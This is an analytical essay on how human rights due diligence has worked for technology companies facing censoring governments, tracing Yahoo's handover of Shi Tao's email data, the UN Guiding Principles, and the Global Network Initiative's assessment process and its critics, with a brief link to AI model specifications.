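# What human rights due diligence has achieved for technology companies under repressive governments, and what it predicts for AI models

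## What does human rights due diligence ask of a company facing a censoring government?

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which a company identifies the harm it may do to people's rights, acts to prevent it, tracks the results and reports on them. Technology companies took up the practice in the mid-2000s, after American internet firms had entered markets where governments expected their help with censorship and surveillance. In 2008, several of them founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with civil society groups, academics and investors to set standards for responding to such governments' demands. In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set a standard for every industry. Much of the early argument about technology companies concerned Yahoo's part in the imprisonment of the Chinese journalist Shi Tao.

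### Yahoo and Shi Tao

Shi Tao worked for a newspaper in Hunan province. On the night of 20 April 2004, he used his Yahoo email account to send his notes on a secret Communist Party directive to a pro-democracy group abroad. The directive barred journalists from covering the upcoming fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. About two days later, the Chinese security service had Yahoo's records of the account.

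*The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider* (Woo, 2007) reconstructs how that happened, largely from Yahoo's own submissions. Roderick Woo was Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, and the case reached him because a Hong Kong subsidiary of Yahoo owned Yahoo China. The State Security Bureau first emailed Yahoo China to ask for the account holder's details. Yahoo China asked for a formal order, and on 22 April the bureau delivered one by hand, with its official stamp, for a criminal investigation into "illegal disclosure of state secrets overseas". Yahoo China's lawyers checked that the order was valid. Customer-care staff pulled the data from servers in China, and the lawyers compared it with the order and approved its release. The bureau received the user's registration information, the network addresses he had logged in from, and some of the contents of his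 emails. It later requested and received more data.

In April 2005 a court in Changsha sentenced Shi Tao to ten years in prison. The court's evidence included account information from Yahoo that tied the message to a phone line at his newspaper. In a statement carried by Prachatai, Reporters Without Borders counted four dissidents whose verdicts mentioned Yahoo's cooperation.

Yahoo's main defence was that Chinese law required it to hand over the data. Its counsel in China had advised that refusing might count as obstructing the state and that whoever refused could be imprisoned for up to three years. The outside experts whom Woo consulted agreed that Yahoo China had a legal duty to comply. Michael Callahan, Yahoo's general counsel, also told Congress in February 2006 that the company had had "no information about the nature of the investigation". This was wrong, because the order named a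 state secrets case. Tom Lantos, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed this out and said that Chinese police habitually used the phrase "state secrets" against political activists (Lantos 2007). He called Yahoo back to Congress.

The transcript of that hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress* (2008), mostly shows two executives apologising while conceding as little as they could. Shi Tao's mother sat behind them. Callahan admitted that he had learned of the "state secrets" wording in October 2006 and had not thought to tell the committee. He still maintained that the phrase had not told Yahoo the case was political, because Chinese secrecy law also covers military, economic and scientific information. He also argued that he could not ask local employees to risk their own freedom by resisting. Lantos called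 the false testimony "inexcusably negligent behavior at best and deliberately deceptive behavior at worst". News reports, including AsiaNews' *Yahoo!, moral "pigmy" for having aided Beijing* (2007), picked up his line "Morally you are pygmies". Jerry Yang, the chief executive, apologised to the families, and Reporters Without Borders' *Disappointing testimony to US congressional hearing by Yahoo! executives* (2007) acknowledged the apology without much warmth.

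About a week later, Yahoo settled a lawsuit by the families of Shi Tao and another prisoner, Wang Xiaoning. The company promised the families financial, humanitarian and legal support and announced a relief fund for other dissidents, according to ABC News' *Yahoo settles lawsuit with Chinese dissidents*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records a later suit in which plaintiffs alleged that the administrator had taken the fund's money for personal use. Shi Tao left prison in August 2013, after nearly nine years, as the Centre's *Chinese man convicted via Yahoo email free* reported.

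Woo cleared the Hong Kong subsidiary, reasoning that nobody had handled the data in Hong Kong and that Chinese law had left the company no choice. He also could not establish that the records identified Shi Tao personally, since he never saw them. Rebecca MacKinnon, who taught journalism at the University of Hong Kong, replied in *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner clears Yahoo! HK in Shi Tao case* (2007) that this did not absolve the American parent. She traced the parent's responsibility to its choice to offer an email service hosted in China. Her view of the case is more useful. By the time an officer brought a stamped order to the Beijing office, Yahoo had few good options left, many fewer than when it was deciding where to host the mailboxes.

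### The responsibility to respect

Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the committee's senior Republican, complained at the hearing that companies had no clear international standards to guide them. In June 2011, less than four years later, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed a standard made up of 31 principles. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the UN's special representative on business and human rights, had developed them over six years of research and consultation. Ruggie's report to the council lays out the three pillars they rest on: states have a duty to protect people against abuse by businesses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need better access to remedy.

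Under the Principles, a company respects rights by not infringing them and by dealing with any harm in which it is involved. This responsibility covers all internationally recognised rights, including free expression and privacy. It exists "over and above compliance with national laws", according to the official commentary, which is published online by Shift, a non-profit that advises companies on the Principles. A company therefore cannot meet it just by obeying local law. The commentary adds that good works elsewhere do not offset a failure to respect rights in a company's own operations. This rules out the defence Yang offered in 2007, that the internet was giving Chinese citizens more information than they had ever had, even though that may well have been true.

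The Principles lack legal force. Shany (2025), in *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, classes the company's part of them as soft law, meaning standards of conduct with no concrete legal obligation behind them. He reports that critics fault the Principles for relying too much on voluntary effort. But he notes that the company's responsibility is direct and applies whether or not the state has ratified the relevant treaties. This matters in China, which signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

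### The steps, and what they would have meant for Yahoo

Due diligence is how a company is supposed to find out whether it is respecting human rights and be able to show that it is. Under the Principles, a company starts by identifying harm it is already doing or might do, drawing on human rights experts and consulting people its products could affect. Yahoo would have had to ask, before opening any accounts in Beijing, what the security services could demand from a server there and who would be using it.

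Next the company acts on what it found, which requires someone with the authority and budget to change the plan. Yahoo was not set up this way. Callahan told Woo that local subsidiaries handled police requests as standard procedure and that headquarters did not hear the details. Lantos accused the company of having nobody in California who was in a position to stop anything.

The company then tracks whether its measures work, using numbers and feedback from the people affected, and reports the results in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. Technology companies usually do this in a transparency report, which lists how many government demands the company received and how it answered them.

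The last step is remedy, which the Principles strictly treat as a separate duty alongside due diligence. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should help to remedy it. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the Principles written with Ruggie's collaboration, lists apologies, restitution, compensation and guarantees that the harm will not recur. Yahoo apologized and settled three and a half years after the disclosure, while Shi Tao was still in prison.

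A human rights impact assessment is narrower than due diligence. It is a single documented study of how one product, country or decision affects people's rights, and it belongs mainly to the first step of due diligence. The George Washington University Civil and Human Rights Law Clinic's *Guidelines for Civil Society Organizations Engaging with ICT Companies* (2024) treats such assessments as one regular component of a larger process. The distinction matters because a company can commission an excellent assessment and then do nothing with it. It can also assess a market on entry and never reassess it, even if conditions change. Yahoo's years in China, from the late 1990s to 2005, were long enough for both the service and the policing of it to change considerably.

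The phrase "due diligence" is ambiguous. According to a critique excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The concept of 'due diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles*, human rights lawyers understand it as a standard of conduct, while business people understand it as a process for managing business risk. The Principles use it in both senses, so a company may complete the process and believe it has met the standard. It may also end up studying the wrong risk. The United Nations guide explicitly distinguishes "human rights risks", which are risks to people, from risks to the company. The two often overlap because, as the Teaching Business and Human Rights Handbook's *Human Rights Due Diligence* observes, a firm that does less harm also runs less risk to its reputation. But harm to people poses little risk to a company's reputation when it is secret, as it often is under repressive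 governments.

### Which harms come first, and whose they are

No company can deal with every harm at once, so the Principles rank harms by severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it reaches (scope), and whether anyone can undo it. Money counts as undoing a harm only to the extent that it can put people back where they were. Ordinary risk management multiplies an event's severity by its likelihood, but under the Principles severity matters most, and likelihood mostly helps decide which harms to address first.

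The handover of Shi Tao's data was tiny in scope because it affected one man. In scale it was close to the worst thing an email provider can do to a user, and nobody can give him back the nine years he spent in prison. Removing a political topic from a search engine has nearly the opposite profile, with a small loss to each of many millions of people, most of it reversible once the filter is removed. The Principles don't say how to weigh these harms against each other, so a company that must choose which to fight gets less help from the definition than it might hope.

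How much a company must do also depends on how it is involved in the harm. Principle 13, as quoted by the Carter Center, requires companies to avoid causing or contributing to harm through their own activities, and to try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to their operations, products or services by a business relationship. A company causes harm when its own act is enough to bring it about, such as publishing a user's private messages. It contributes when it helps another party do harm. Yahoo China's handover fits that description, because the state jailed Shi Tao with Yahoo's records in the case file. A company is only linked to harm when a partner does the damage using the company's product or brand and the company has not contributed. It then owes no remedy, but under the Principles it should use its leverage, meaning its power to change the partner's conduct, and seek more if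 it has too little.

These categories can have odd results. In October 2005 Yahoo transferred Yahoo China to the Chinese company Alibaba in exchange for a stake of about 40 percent. If the police had demanded another journalist's emails in 2006, Yahoo would arguably have been only "linked" to the harm, whereas a year earlier it would have "contributed" to it. Its responsibility would have been smaller, but the journalist would have been just as exposed, as Lantos told Yang. Yang sat on Alibaba's board and said that Yahoo no longer controlled day-to-day operations.

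### When the law itself is the problem

In nearly every hard case in this field, the government's demand is lawful in its own country. Under *Guiding Principle 23* (text from Global NAPs), a company should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights. When the two conflict, it should "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue. The United Nations guide generally counts arbitrary and prolonged detention as gross abuses, so a case like Shi Tao's would rank among the most serious.

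Under the commentary, a company that cannot fully meet its responsibility should respect rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate the effort. The Principles do not call for it to break the law or leave the country. BIICL, a legal research institute in London, lists the possible responses as complying in some alternative way, complying late, challenging the law in court, refusing ("responsible non-compliance"), and leaving the country. The rule is so flexible that a company can defend almost any of these, which has drawn criticism. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, studied technology companies in China, Vietnam and Myanmar and found that they too often cite domestic law as a justification without trying hard to minimise their cooperation.

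To decide whether a demand conflicts with human rights in the first place, companies borrow a test that international law applies to states. A restriction on expression is legitimate only if it passes three parts:

1. It is set by law, in terms precise enough for people to know what they may not do.
2. It pursues a legitimate aim, such as national security, public order or the rights of others.
3. It is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

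A similar test governs intrusions on privacy. ARTICLE 19 says that state-imposed filtering is too imprecise to pass and that blocking a whole social media platform is disproportionate. The order for Shi Tao's data looks weak on the first part of the test, since Callahan himself described Chinese secrecy law as vague and overbroad. National security is formally a legitimate aim, but ten years in prison for passing on instructions to the press is very hard to call proportionate.

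That verdict is easy to reach in hindsight. In April 2004, Yahoo China's lawyers had only an account name and a reference to state secrets, and security services usually explain little more than that. A company cannot weigh necessity and proportionality without the facts of a case. In practice, it has to apply the test earlier, to a country's laws and how its courts use them, and use the result to decide what to build there.

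### What governments ask for

Government demands come in several kinds, and they leave a company very different amounts of room.

- **Removal.** The state wants a post taken down, a website dropped from search results, or an account hidden from users in that country.
- **User data.** The state wants to know who someone is, where they logged in, or what they wrote.
- **Local storage.** The law requires the company to keep data about the country's users on servers inside the country, a rule known as data localisation.
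- **Local staff.** The law requires an office or a named representative in the country. This gives officials somebody to talk to, and somebody to arrest.
- **Shutdowns.** The state orders a network operator to cut or slow a service, or the whole internet, in a region or nationwide.
- **Changes to the product.** The state wants something built in or taken out: a keyword filter, real-name registration, weaker encryption, a missing app.

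Orders to remove content or hand over user data usually arrive one at a time, so a lawyer can read each one, ask for its legal basis, and narrow or contest it. Rules on data storage and staff apply before such an order arrives and determine how much a company risks by refusing it. Yahoo had stored its Chinese users' mail on servers in China and employed people subject to Chinese criminal law, so the officers who came on 22 April needed only a written demand. A shutdown order gives an operator hours at most to respond, and often no chance to protect specific people. A change to the product affects every user at once and may involve no individual orders that could be counted in a transparency report.

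### Where change would show, and why it is hard to prove

Adopting due diligence might make a difference at four levels. The company may make a commitment, such as a policy on free expression. It may change its procedures, for example by setting up a review team, requiring every order to be in writing, or carrying out an assessment before each launch. It may make different decisions, such as refusing an order, moving a server or staying out of a market. And users may be better off, because fewer of them go to prison or more of them can read the news.

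The levels can come apart completely. In 2004 Yahoo China had a procedure of the kind that later guidance recommends. It insisted on a formal order, had lawyers check it, and matched the data against the request. Every check worked and the outcome was a ten-year sentence. By 2007 Yang could tell Congress about a new team of senior staff from many departments, a formal human rights assessment of new products and market-entry plans, two university fellowships and talks on an industry code. All of these are commitments or procedures, apart from the fellowships, which are philanthropy. He named no order that Yahoo had refused as a result. Where policies and procedures are in place and decisions stay as they would have been anyway, the result is paper compliance, and from outside it looks much the same as the real thing. (Yahoo's later conduct in Vietnam is better evidence.)

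Decisions and effects are hard to document, mainly because the important records are secret. Woo, a regulator with statutory powers and a formal complaint to investigate, asked Yahoo for the order, its correspondence with the bureau and the data it had handed over. Yahoo provided none of them, on the ground that disclosure might break Chinese secrecy law. Researchers, who lack Woo's powers, cannot expect to see such records either. Two decades later, ARTICLE 19 found that companies disclose so little about their decisions in China that outsiders cannot tell how they weigh human rights against local law.

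Even if a company opened its files, they would not show what would have happened otherwise. Yahoo announced the sale of its Chinese business in the summer of 2005, before the press reported its role in the Shi Tao case, and Yang explained the sale as a way to gain local management and expertise. But the deal closed that autumn, when newspapers were covering the case, so an observer who knew only the closing date might mistake it for a retreat on principle. It is also hard to tell how much Yahoo's role affected the outcome for Shi Tao. The court in Changsha also had his written confession, and nobody can say for certain that the police would have failed to find him without Yahoo.

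Comparing companies provides limited evidence of whether due diligence works, because companies choose whether to take part. A firm that joins a scheme such as the GNI may already have been more careful than its rivals, or may have received worse press. Yahoo entered the talks on an industry code within months of its first appearance before Congress. If its conduct improved afterwards, the reason could have been due diligence or fear of being called before Congress again. The most convincing evidence would be a decision that followed an assessment, departed from the company's earlier plan, put it at some disadvantage, and went against what similar companies were doing at the time. Few cases will meet all four conditions.

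AI developers now face the same questions. A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a written statement of how an AI model should behave. A refusal policy is the rules and training that determine which requests the model declines or answers only in part. A government that once told a search engine to drop a subject can tell a developer to have its model avoid it. A published specification is a commitment, like Yahoo's policies, and someone still has to establish how it affects decisions and users.

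## How does the Global Network Initiative check its members, and what have the checks found?

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) started work in 2008, while Shi Tao was still in prison, with Yahoo, Google and Microsoft as its founding companies. Min Aung, who manages the GNI's company assessments, writes in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (2025) that it began with 22 members. *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) puts the membership at 125 after growth in 2025. Only a minority of members are companies, and the GNI listed 15 of them for its latest round of checks.

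The three founding companies were internet and software firms, but telecom operators and equipment makers joined later and by 2021 made up seven of the eleven companies under assessment. This change affects what a promise to resist governments can mean. An email provider can keep its servers out of a country (Yahoo failed to do so in China), but a phone company needs masts, a licence and employees there.

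### What members promise

Members sign up to a short set of Principles and a longer set of Implementation Guidelines. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, the core of the Principles is that where local law conflicts with human rights, a company should avoid or minimise the harm, honour rights "to the greatest extent possible", and be able to show that it tried. This is close to the UN's Guiding Principle 23 and just as open to interpretation.

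Under the Guidelines, which are more practical, a company should ask the government to follow its own legal procedure and to put the demand in writing with its legal basis, though the GNI accepts spoken orders in emergencies where local law allows them. The company should read the demand narrowly, for instance by applying it only within that government's jurisdiction, and keep a record. If the demand looks overbroad or unlawful, the company can ask for changes, seek help from other officials or human rights bodies, go to a local court, or refuse. *The GNI Principles at Work*, the Global Network Initiative's public report on its 2021/22 assessments, says a company need not go to court every time and may choose which cases to bring based on severity, cost, the odds of winning and whether the case is part of a larger trend.

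Yahoo China's handling of the order for Shi Tao's data would have met much of this, but it would have fallen short of the rest of the Guidelines, which call for board oversight, impact assessments where the risks are high, and a way to refer hard cases to senior management.

### How an assessment works

A new member assesses itself after a year. An outside assessor then examines it every two to three years, under rules published in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024).

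The company chooses its assessor from a pool of law firms, auditors and consultancies that the GNI has accredited and trained. The company and the assessor sign their own contract, which covers the fee, the timetable and confidentiality. So the company hires and pays its assessor, as companies do with financial auditors. To protect the assessor's independence, the GNI restricts gifts and bars the assessor from taking a job or GNI-related work with the company for 12 months after the assessment. Assessments come at least two years apart, so the bar expires before the next one and the assessor could be hired again.

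The first part of the assessment, the process review, is a questionnaire about what the company has in place, such as who on the board hears about human rights, which staff get training, what triggers an impact assessment, and what happens when an official sends an order without the required paperwork. The suggested length is 50 words for explaining how the board oversees the work and 500 for explaining how the company handles government demands. The company answers yes or no on whether its policies ensure that it challenges improper demands in local courts in appropriate circumstances, but it isn't asked how many it has challenged. The company may draft most of the answers itself, and the assessor then verifies them and takes responsibility for the result.

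The second part is a set of about eight cases from the period under review. Four should concern specific government demands, split between expression and privacy. The GNI also strongly suggests including at least two that show how due diligence findings affected the company's decisions. Both the company and the GNI's non-company members propose cases, and the company and the assessor agree on the final list. If they leave out a case that the non-company members proposed, the assessor has to explain why. For each demand, the assessor reads the original documents, interviews the people who dealt with it, and records which agency made it, whether that agency followed its own country's law, what the company did, and whether the company reduced the harm.

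The GNI discourages choosing a case if the company cannot share enough detail for a proper discussion. This makes for better meetings, but it tends to exclude the most secret demands, which are often the worst. Shi Tao's case would have been a poor candidate because Yahoo would not show the order even to a privacy commissioner.

The company then reviews the report twice before it goes to the GNI. It can correct errors, suggest revisions and remove confidential material, and the assessor needs the company's express permission to include anything non-public. A law firm also reads the report for antitrust problems, because rival companies will read it. The assessor must state whether the company gave enough access, and identify anything it withheld that materially affected the assessment.

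In the fourth cycle of assessments, the GNI's board questioned each company and its assessor, sent them out of the room and held a confidential vote. Ten of the board's 22 members at the time were from companies.

### What counts as good enough

The board looks for "a good faith effort" to put the GNI Principles into practice, "with improvement over time". This standard has no score or threshold. The GNI says that a rating would soon be out of date because technology and laws keep changing, and that its board cannot determine whether a company acted well on each of the thousands of requests a company receives in a year.

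The assessment therefore does not judge how a company handled any individual case, including the eight or so that the assessor studies. The board considers these cases as part of the company's whole record, mainly to see whether its procedures work in practice. In principle, a company could hand over a dissident's emails and still meet the standard if the rest of its record was good.

Because the standard includes "improvement over time", a company that starts with weak procedures can satisfy the board by strengthening them. The GNI treats a company's response to earlier recommendations as an important factor, but the recommendations are not binding. A company may reject one if it explains why to the board.

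The GNI can sanction its members. If an assessor finds a compliance problem, the company must write a corrective plan with measures of success and a timeline. The board can place the company under special review if the plan fails, for 120 days or longer if necessary, and can eventually end the company's membership.

### The fourth cycle, 2021/22

The fourth cycle covered company conduct from October 2019 to October 2021. Six assessor organisations held 114 interviews at 11 companies and wrote up 88 cases, 68 of them in response to suggestions from non-company members. The companies were BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone and Yahoo. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*, the board found that all 11 were making good-faith efforts with improvement over time.

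The companies all received the same verdict, so only the summaries show how they differ. Google had created a council of senior executives that meets quarterly on human rights. Vodafone had added three new controls on how its national subsidiaries help law enforcement, and the board asked how much influence Vodafone had over partner companies it does not run. Ericsson, which sells network equipment, scores each potential sale for risk by product, country, customer and purpose. Its review included a discussion of how to add network shutdowns to that system. Their absence is a sizeable gap, because Ericsson's customers are the ones that receive shutdown orders. Yahoo had just changed owners, and its assessors mostly urged it to keep its procedures through the transition.

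At BT, the director of corporate affairs has the authority to end a product or service whose effect on human rights is unacceptable. The UN Guiding Principles call for this kind of authority, but the GNI's summary of BT includes no example of the director using it.

The assessors made 66 recommendations, which the GNI sorted by subject:

| Subject | Number | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | Internal structures 10, training 6, board oversight 4, escalation 2, senior management 2 |
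| Transparency and engagement | 17 | Internal communications 3, transparency reports 2, governments 2, people whose rights are at stake 1, other 9 |
| Expression and privacy in practice | 13 | Policies and procedures 12, other 1 |
| Due diligence and risk management | 12 | Risk management 5, due diligence 4, impact assessments 2, other business relationships 1 |

The board added six of its own, on matters such as resources for human rights teams and policies in more languages.

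Most of the assessors' recommendations are about organisation. BT's assessor, for example, suggested training the company's directors on the GNI Principles and mentioning the GNI more often in training materials. Only two recommendations dealt with impact assessments, though the assessors were not especially happy with how companies carried these out. They wanted companies to stick to a documented method, keep better records of the decisions made during an assessment, and be more open about the results. They also worried that knowledge of human rights procedures could end up confined to one department or even one person.

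There are signs that companies follow such advice. After the third cycle they created senior human rights posts, trained more staff, tightened their rules for escalating difficult demands and expanded their transparency reports. Vodafone added standard human rights questions to its existing processes. These are changes in procedure, and companies outside the GNI may have made similar ones in the same years. The GNI also noticed that its new recommendations resembled the old ones. It took this as proof that improvement is continuous, but it could just as well mean that companies had left the same gaps open for three more years.

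The cases should be better evidence because they involve actual decisions. The GNI's overview sorts them by how restrictive the country was and by topic. It puts 39 under specific government requests and 44 under the broader context of a company's operations, for a total of 83, five short of the 88 cases. It gives no count of how often the companies complied, narrowed the request or refused. The report came out no earlier than the end of August 2023, almost two years after the period it covers, and without the case descriptions, which the GNI promised in a supplement.

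### Has any company ever failed?

All 19 determinations in the Global Network Initiative's first, second and fourth assessment cycles were favourable. In April 2012, the Global Network Initiative (2012) announced an early independent assessment and reported progress. The first full cycle ended in January 2014, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported the result in *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression*. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* called it another step forward. In July 2016, the Global Network Initiative (2016) declared Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo "compliant with the GNI Principles". The fourth cycle, in 2021/22, produced the other 11 determinations.

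Nine of the companies assessed in the third cycle, in 2018/19, were still members for the fourth and satisfied the board again.

No company has failed, probably in part because companies volunteer for the GNI and one that expected to fail would be unlikely to join. A new member also assesses itself before any outsider does, which gives it time to fix its worst gaps before a vote. But the GNI judges companies on effort and improvement, and much weaker companies would also meet that standard. Because every company passes, an investor choosing between Google and Orange can't tell from their determinations which is more careful.

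The GNI seems aware that its verdicts can sound stronger than they are. It used the word "compliant" itself in 2016, but in its 2024 rules it tells companies to avoid "compliance" and "pass" when they announce their results, and to keep to the wording about good faith.

### The fifth cycle

The GNI changed its procedure for the fifth cycle, which started with assessor training in June 2024. According to Aung, it did so because the membership had grown much faster than the board, leaving most members with no part in the assessments, and because reviewing 11 companies at about the same time had put too much work into a short period. The GNI now staggers the assessments, and a task force reads each report first. The task force is drawn from a committee open to all members who accept its training and confidentiality rules. Task force members get online access to the report three weeks before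 they meet, but may not download or print it. They then spend at least an hour on each company and make an initial determination, and the board makes the final decision.

The initial vote requires the support of two-thirds of the task force and at least half of each group within it, and the company under review does not vote. The second condition lets a majority of the civil society members block a favourable finding by the task force, and a majority of the company members block a formal recommendation to another company.

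Companies may now also ask the committee for advice on a difficult current case before their assessment, in what the GNI calls a tabletop exercise. This is optional, but it may matter more than the new voting rules because outsiders can object while the company is still deciding what to do. An ordinary assessment covers decisions that are months or years old.

Six companies completed assessments in 2025: Verizon, the African mobile operator MTN, the Wikimedia Foundation, Google, Meta and Zoom. The assessments were the first for MTN, Wikimedia and Zoom. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) mostly describes the established members' internal structures. Google has merged its human rights council into a wider compliance council. At Meta, two senior executives share oversight and can take a problem to the chief executive. Verizon requires a specialised legal review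 of high-risk demands from foreign governments.

The recommendations to the newcomers are more revealing, though all three still concern procedure. Zoom should set up a dedicated human rights function under senior direction, which every company in the fourth cycle already had. Wikimedia should write down how it responds to government demands, so that its answers are consistent across countries. MTN should simplify its digital rights handbook and adapt it to local conditions for regional staff who are not experts. Those staff are likely to be the first to see a government order, as Yahoo's were in Beijing, so a handbook they find hard to use is a serious weakness.

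The cycle has also run late. Aung expected the last assessments in the second half of 2025, but Anjum lists Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare among the 2026 assessments. The GNI will publish those results in 2027. BT and Vodafone both satisfied the board in the fourth cycle but are missing from the list for the fifth in the GNI's FAQ, which doesn't explain why.

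### The critics

The best-known departure from the GNI came in October 2013, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) resigned. EFF, a digital rights group, had been a member from the start and had helped negotiate the GNI's founding documents. Its resignation letter still praised the exchange of knowledge between companies and human rights groups (EFF, 2013). But after the news about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, EFF had lost confidence that the member companies were free to speak about their own privacy and security systems, and it would no longer sign joint statements with them. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, could uncover weaknesses that a government had created in secret.

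In July, before EFF left, the Global Network Initiative (2013) had already joined a call for the US government to be more open about surveillance. Three weeks after EFF left, the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) backed a request by six companies for new legislation. Neither step resolved EFF's objection to the audits. In its report on the fourth cycle, the GNI still listed secret US national security orders among the things companies may be unable to show an assessor. EFF was writing about the US government, but its argument applies at least as strongly to a government like China's, which can treat the order itself as a state secret.

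A second exit followed in February 2016, when Labowitz and Posner withdrew the research centre they directed at New York University (Labowitz and Posner, 2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*).

Even where no government imposes secrecy, companies can withhold material from assessors to protect trade secrets, users' privacy or their lawyers' advice. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that claims of attorney-client privilege had restricted what assessors could see. In the fourth cycle, every assessor told the board that access had been sufficient. Some had worked around restrictions, for example by interviewing managers or reading secure documents on an employee's screen. The public cannot check the assessors' judgment, because their reports stay confidential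 unless the board agrees to release them.

The GNI defends this on the ground that companies would otherwise tell its members much less, and that publicity could make it harder for companies to go on resisting. That is a good argument for hiding the details of a case, because a government that learned how a company had narrowed its order would write the next one more tightly. The argument is weaker for totals, since the GNI could publish how many of the 39 requests in its fourth cycle ended in refusal without naming any country.

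Another objection is that companies have too much control over their own assessment. They choose and pay the assessor, may write the first draft of the report, help choose the cases and hold seats on the board. The usual reply is that outsiders are present at nearly every stage. Juan Carlos Lara of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, considers the involvement of human rights organisations a significant safeguard, and non-company members held 12 of the board's 22 seats in the fourth cycle. But a majority is worth less when those members depend on a report from which the company has had two chances to remove material, and when the GNI's current rules forbid them to ask the assessor questions aimed at getting that material back.

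The choice of cases is a separate problem, which the GNI acknowledges. Eight cases out of thousands of requests can't support conclusions about the rest. This matters little for learning about a company's procedures, because a difficult case picked by an outsider reveals more about them than a routine one. But the cases don't show whether the company usually resists or complies. Assessors could partly fix this with little extra work by adding a few cases at random from the records of incoming demands, which the Guidelines already ask companies to keep where they can.

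These complaints reflect a wider disagreement about multistakeholder bodies, in which companies share control with their critics. Supporters can fairly doubt that anyone else would check the companies, since the state where the harm happens is usually the one making the demand, and the company's home government may have secret orders of its own. Within the GNI, NGOs and investors can at least question companies about documents that the public never sees. Opponents answer that an NGO lends its credibility to a finding without being allowed to discuss the reasons for it, which was roughly EFF's reason for leaving. They can also object that the people most at risk have little part in the process. Of the 19 members who joined in 2025, seven came from outside Europe and North America, and one of the 66 recommendations in the fourth cycle concerned engagement with the people affected.

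The GNI claims to serve both learning and accountability, which need different rules. Companies speak more openly about their failures in private, but outsiders can hold a company to account only for what they know. On most disputed points, the GNI has chosen the rules that suit learning.

### Did resistance make governments' powers grow?

In its report on the fourth cycle, the GNI makes one claim about effects rather than procedure. It says that fifteen years earlier most governments had little or no clear authority to demand user data or censorship, especially from internet services, and that many have since widened their legal powers and found less direct methods, "in no small part in response to push back by GNI members". If true, this is important evidence that companies had really been refusing, because governments would otherwise have had no reason to respond.

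The claim has some logic behind it. If a foreign company can ignore a government's orders, that government has a motive to require local servers and local staff. Laws requiring each have spread, and the GNI notes that people call the staffing laws "hostage provisions". Several of the 14 government tactics on the GNI's list bypass the company's judgement altogether. With direct access, for instance, officials tap a network's data without asking or even telling the operator. Governments also use spyware, buy personal data from brokers and run fake apps.

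But the GNI doesn't name any law that a government passed because a member had refused an order, or any official who gave that reason. Other explanations fit the same trend. Far more people used the internet in 2023 than in 2008, which gave governments that wanted to control public debate more reason to control it online. Companies outside the GNI also resisted demands, so it is hard to attribute the trend to GNI members in particular. The starting point is also doubtful for some countries. In 2004, China already had the legal power to compel Yahoo China to hand over data, and the GNI itself observes that governments have long put pressure on phone companies' local employees.

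To test the GNI's claim fairly, one would need to check whether particular laws followed a refusal by a GNI member, whether ministers or drafters mentioned the refusal, and whether similar countries without such a dispute passed the same law anyway. The GNI has not offered such evidence, so its claim remains a plausible guess by an organisation with an interest in the answer. Even if the guess is right, it does not show that users ended up safer, because a state that can read the traffic directly no longer needs to send the company an order.

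## When has an assessment changed what a company built, where it kept data or whether it stayed?

The GNI's confidential files may describe many decisions that an impact assessment changed, but only a few such cases are public. The best candidate is Yahoo's expansion in Vietnam, which began while Shi Tao was still in prison.

### Yahoo in Vietnam

Yahoo launched a Vietnamese-language blogging service, 360plus, on 29 April 2008, according to the Hanoi Times' *Yahoo penetrates deeper in Vietnamese market* (2008). More than 95 percent of Vietnam's 18 million internet users already had Yahoo's email and instant messaging, according to a study that Yahoo helped conduct. Blogging there was clearly risky. The country had jailed 30 people for online dissent since 2002, and in the month of the launch police arrested an outspoken blogger, Nguyen Hoang Hai, on a charge of tax evasion.

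These figures come from *Yahoo's Delicate Dance in Vietnam* (2009), a BusinessWeek article that the Vietnamese opposition group Viet Tan reposted. The article also says that, as a precaution, Yahoo kept the servers for its Vietnamese-language services in Singapore and adapted its terms of service and legal structures to prepare for government action. Staff in Singapore decided which posts to take down, so officials would gain little by pressuring Yahoo's office in Ho Chi Minh City (Tech Wire Asia's *Analysing Yahoo's dominance in Vietnam* gives this as Yahoo's own account). In Beijing, the police had needed only one stamped order to reach the mailboxes, the staff who could open them and the lawyers who could approve it.

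KLP's *Decision to rescind exclusion of Yahoo! Inc* (2014) implies that an assessment led Yahoo to use servers in Singapore. KLP, a Norwegian pension company, had dropped Yahoo from its investments in 2005 over the Shi Tao case. When it readmitted Yahoo, it cited the Singapore servers as an example of the company's due diligence on new operations. KLP says Yahoo moved the servers out of Vietnam after the government announced tighter rules on criticism of the regime. But its only source is the BusinessWeek article, which reports that Yahoo located the servers in Singapore, not that it moved them there, and doesn't mention an assessment. The difference matters because Yahoo would have been thinking ahead if it never put the servers in Vietnam, but only reacting to events if it moved them after the announcement.

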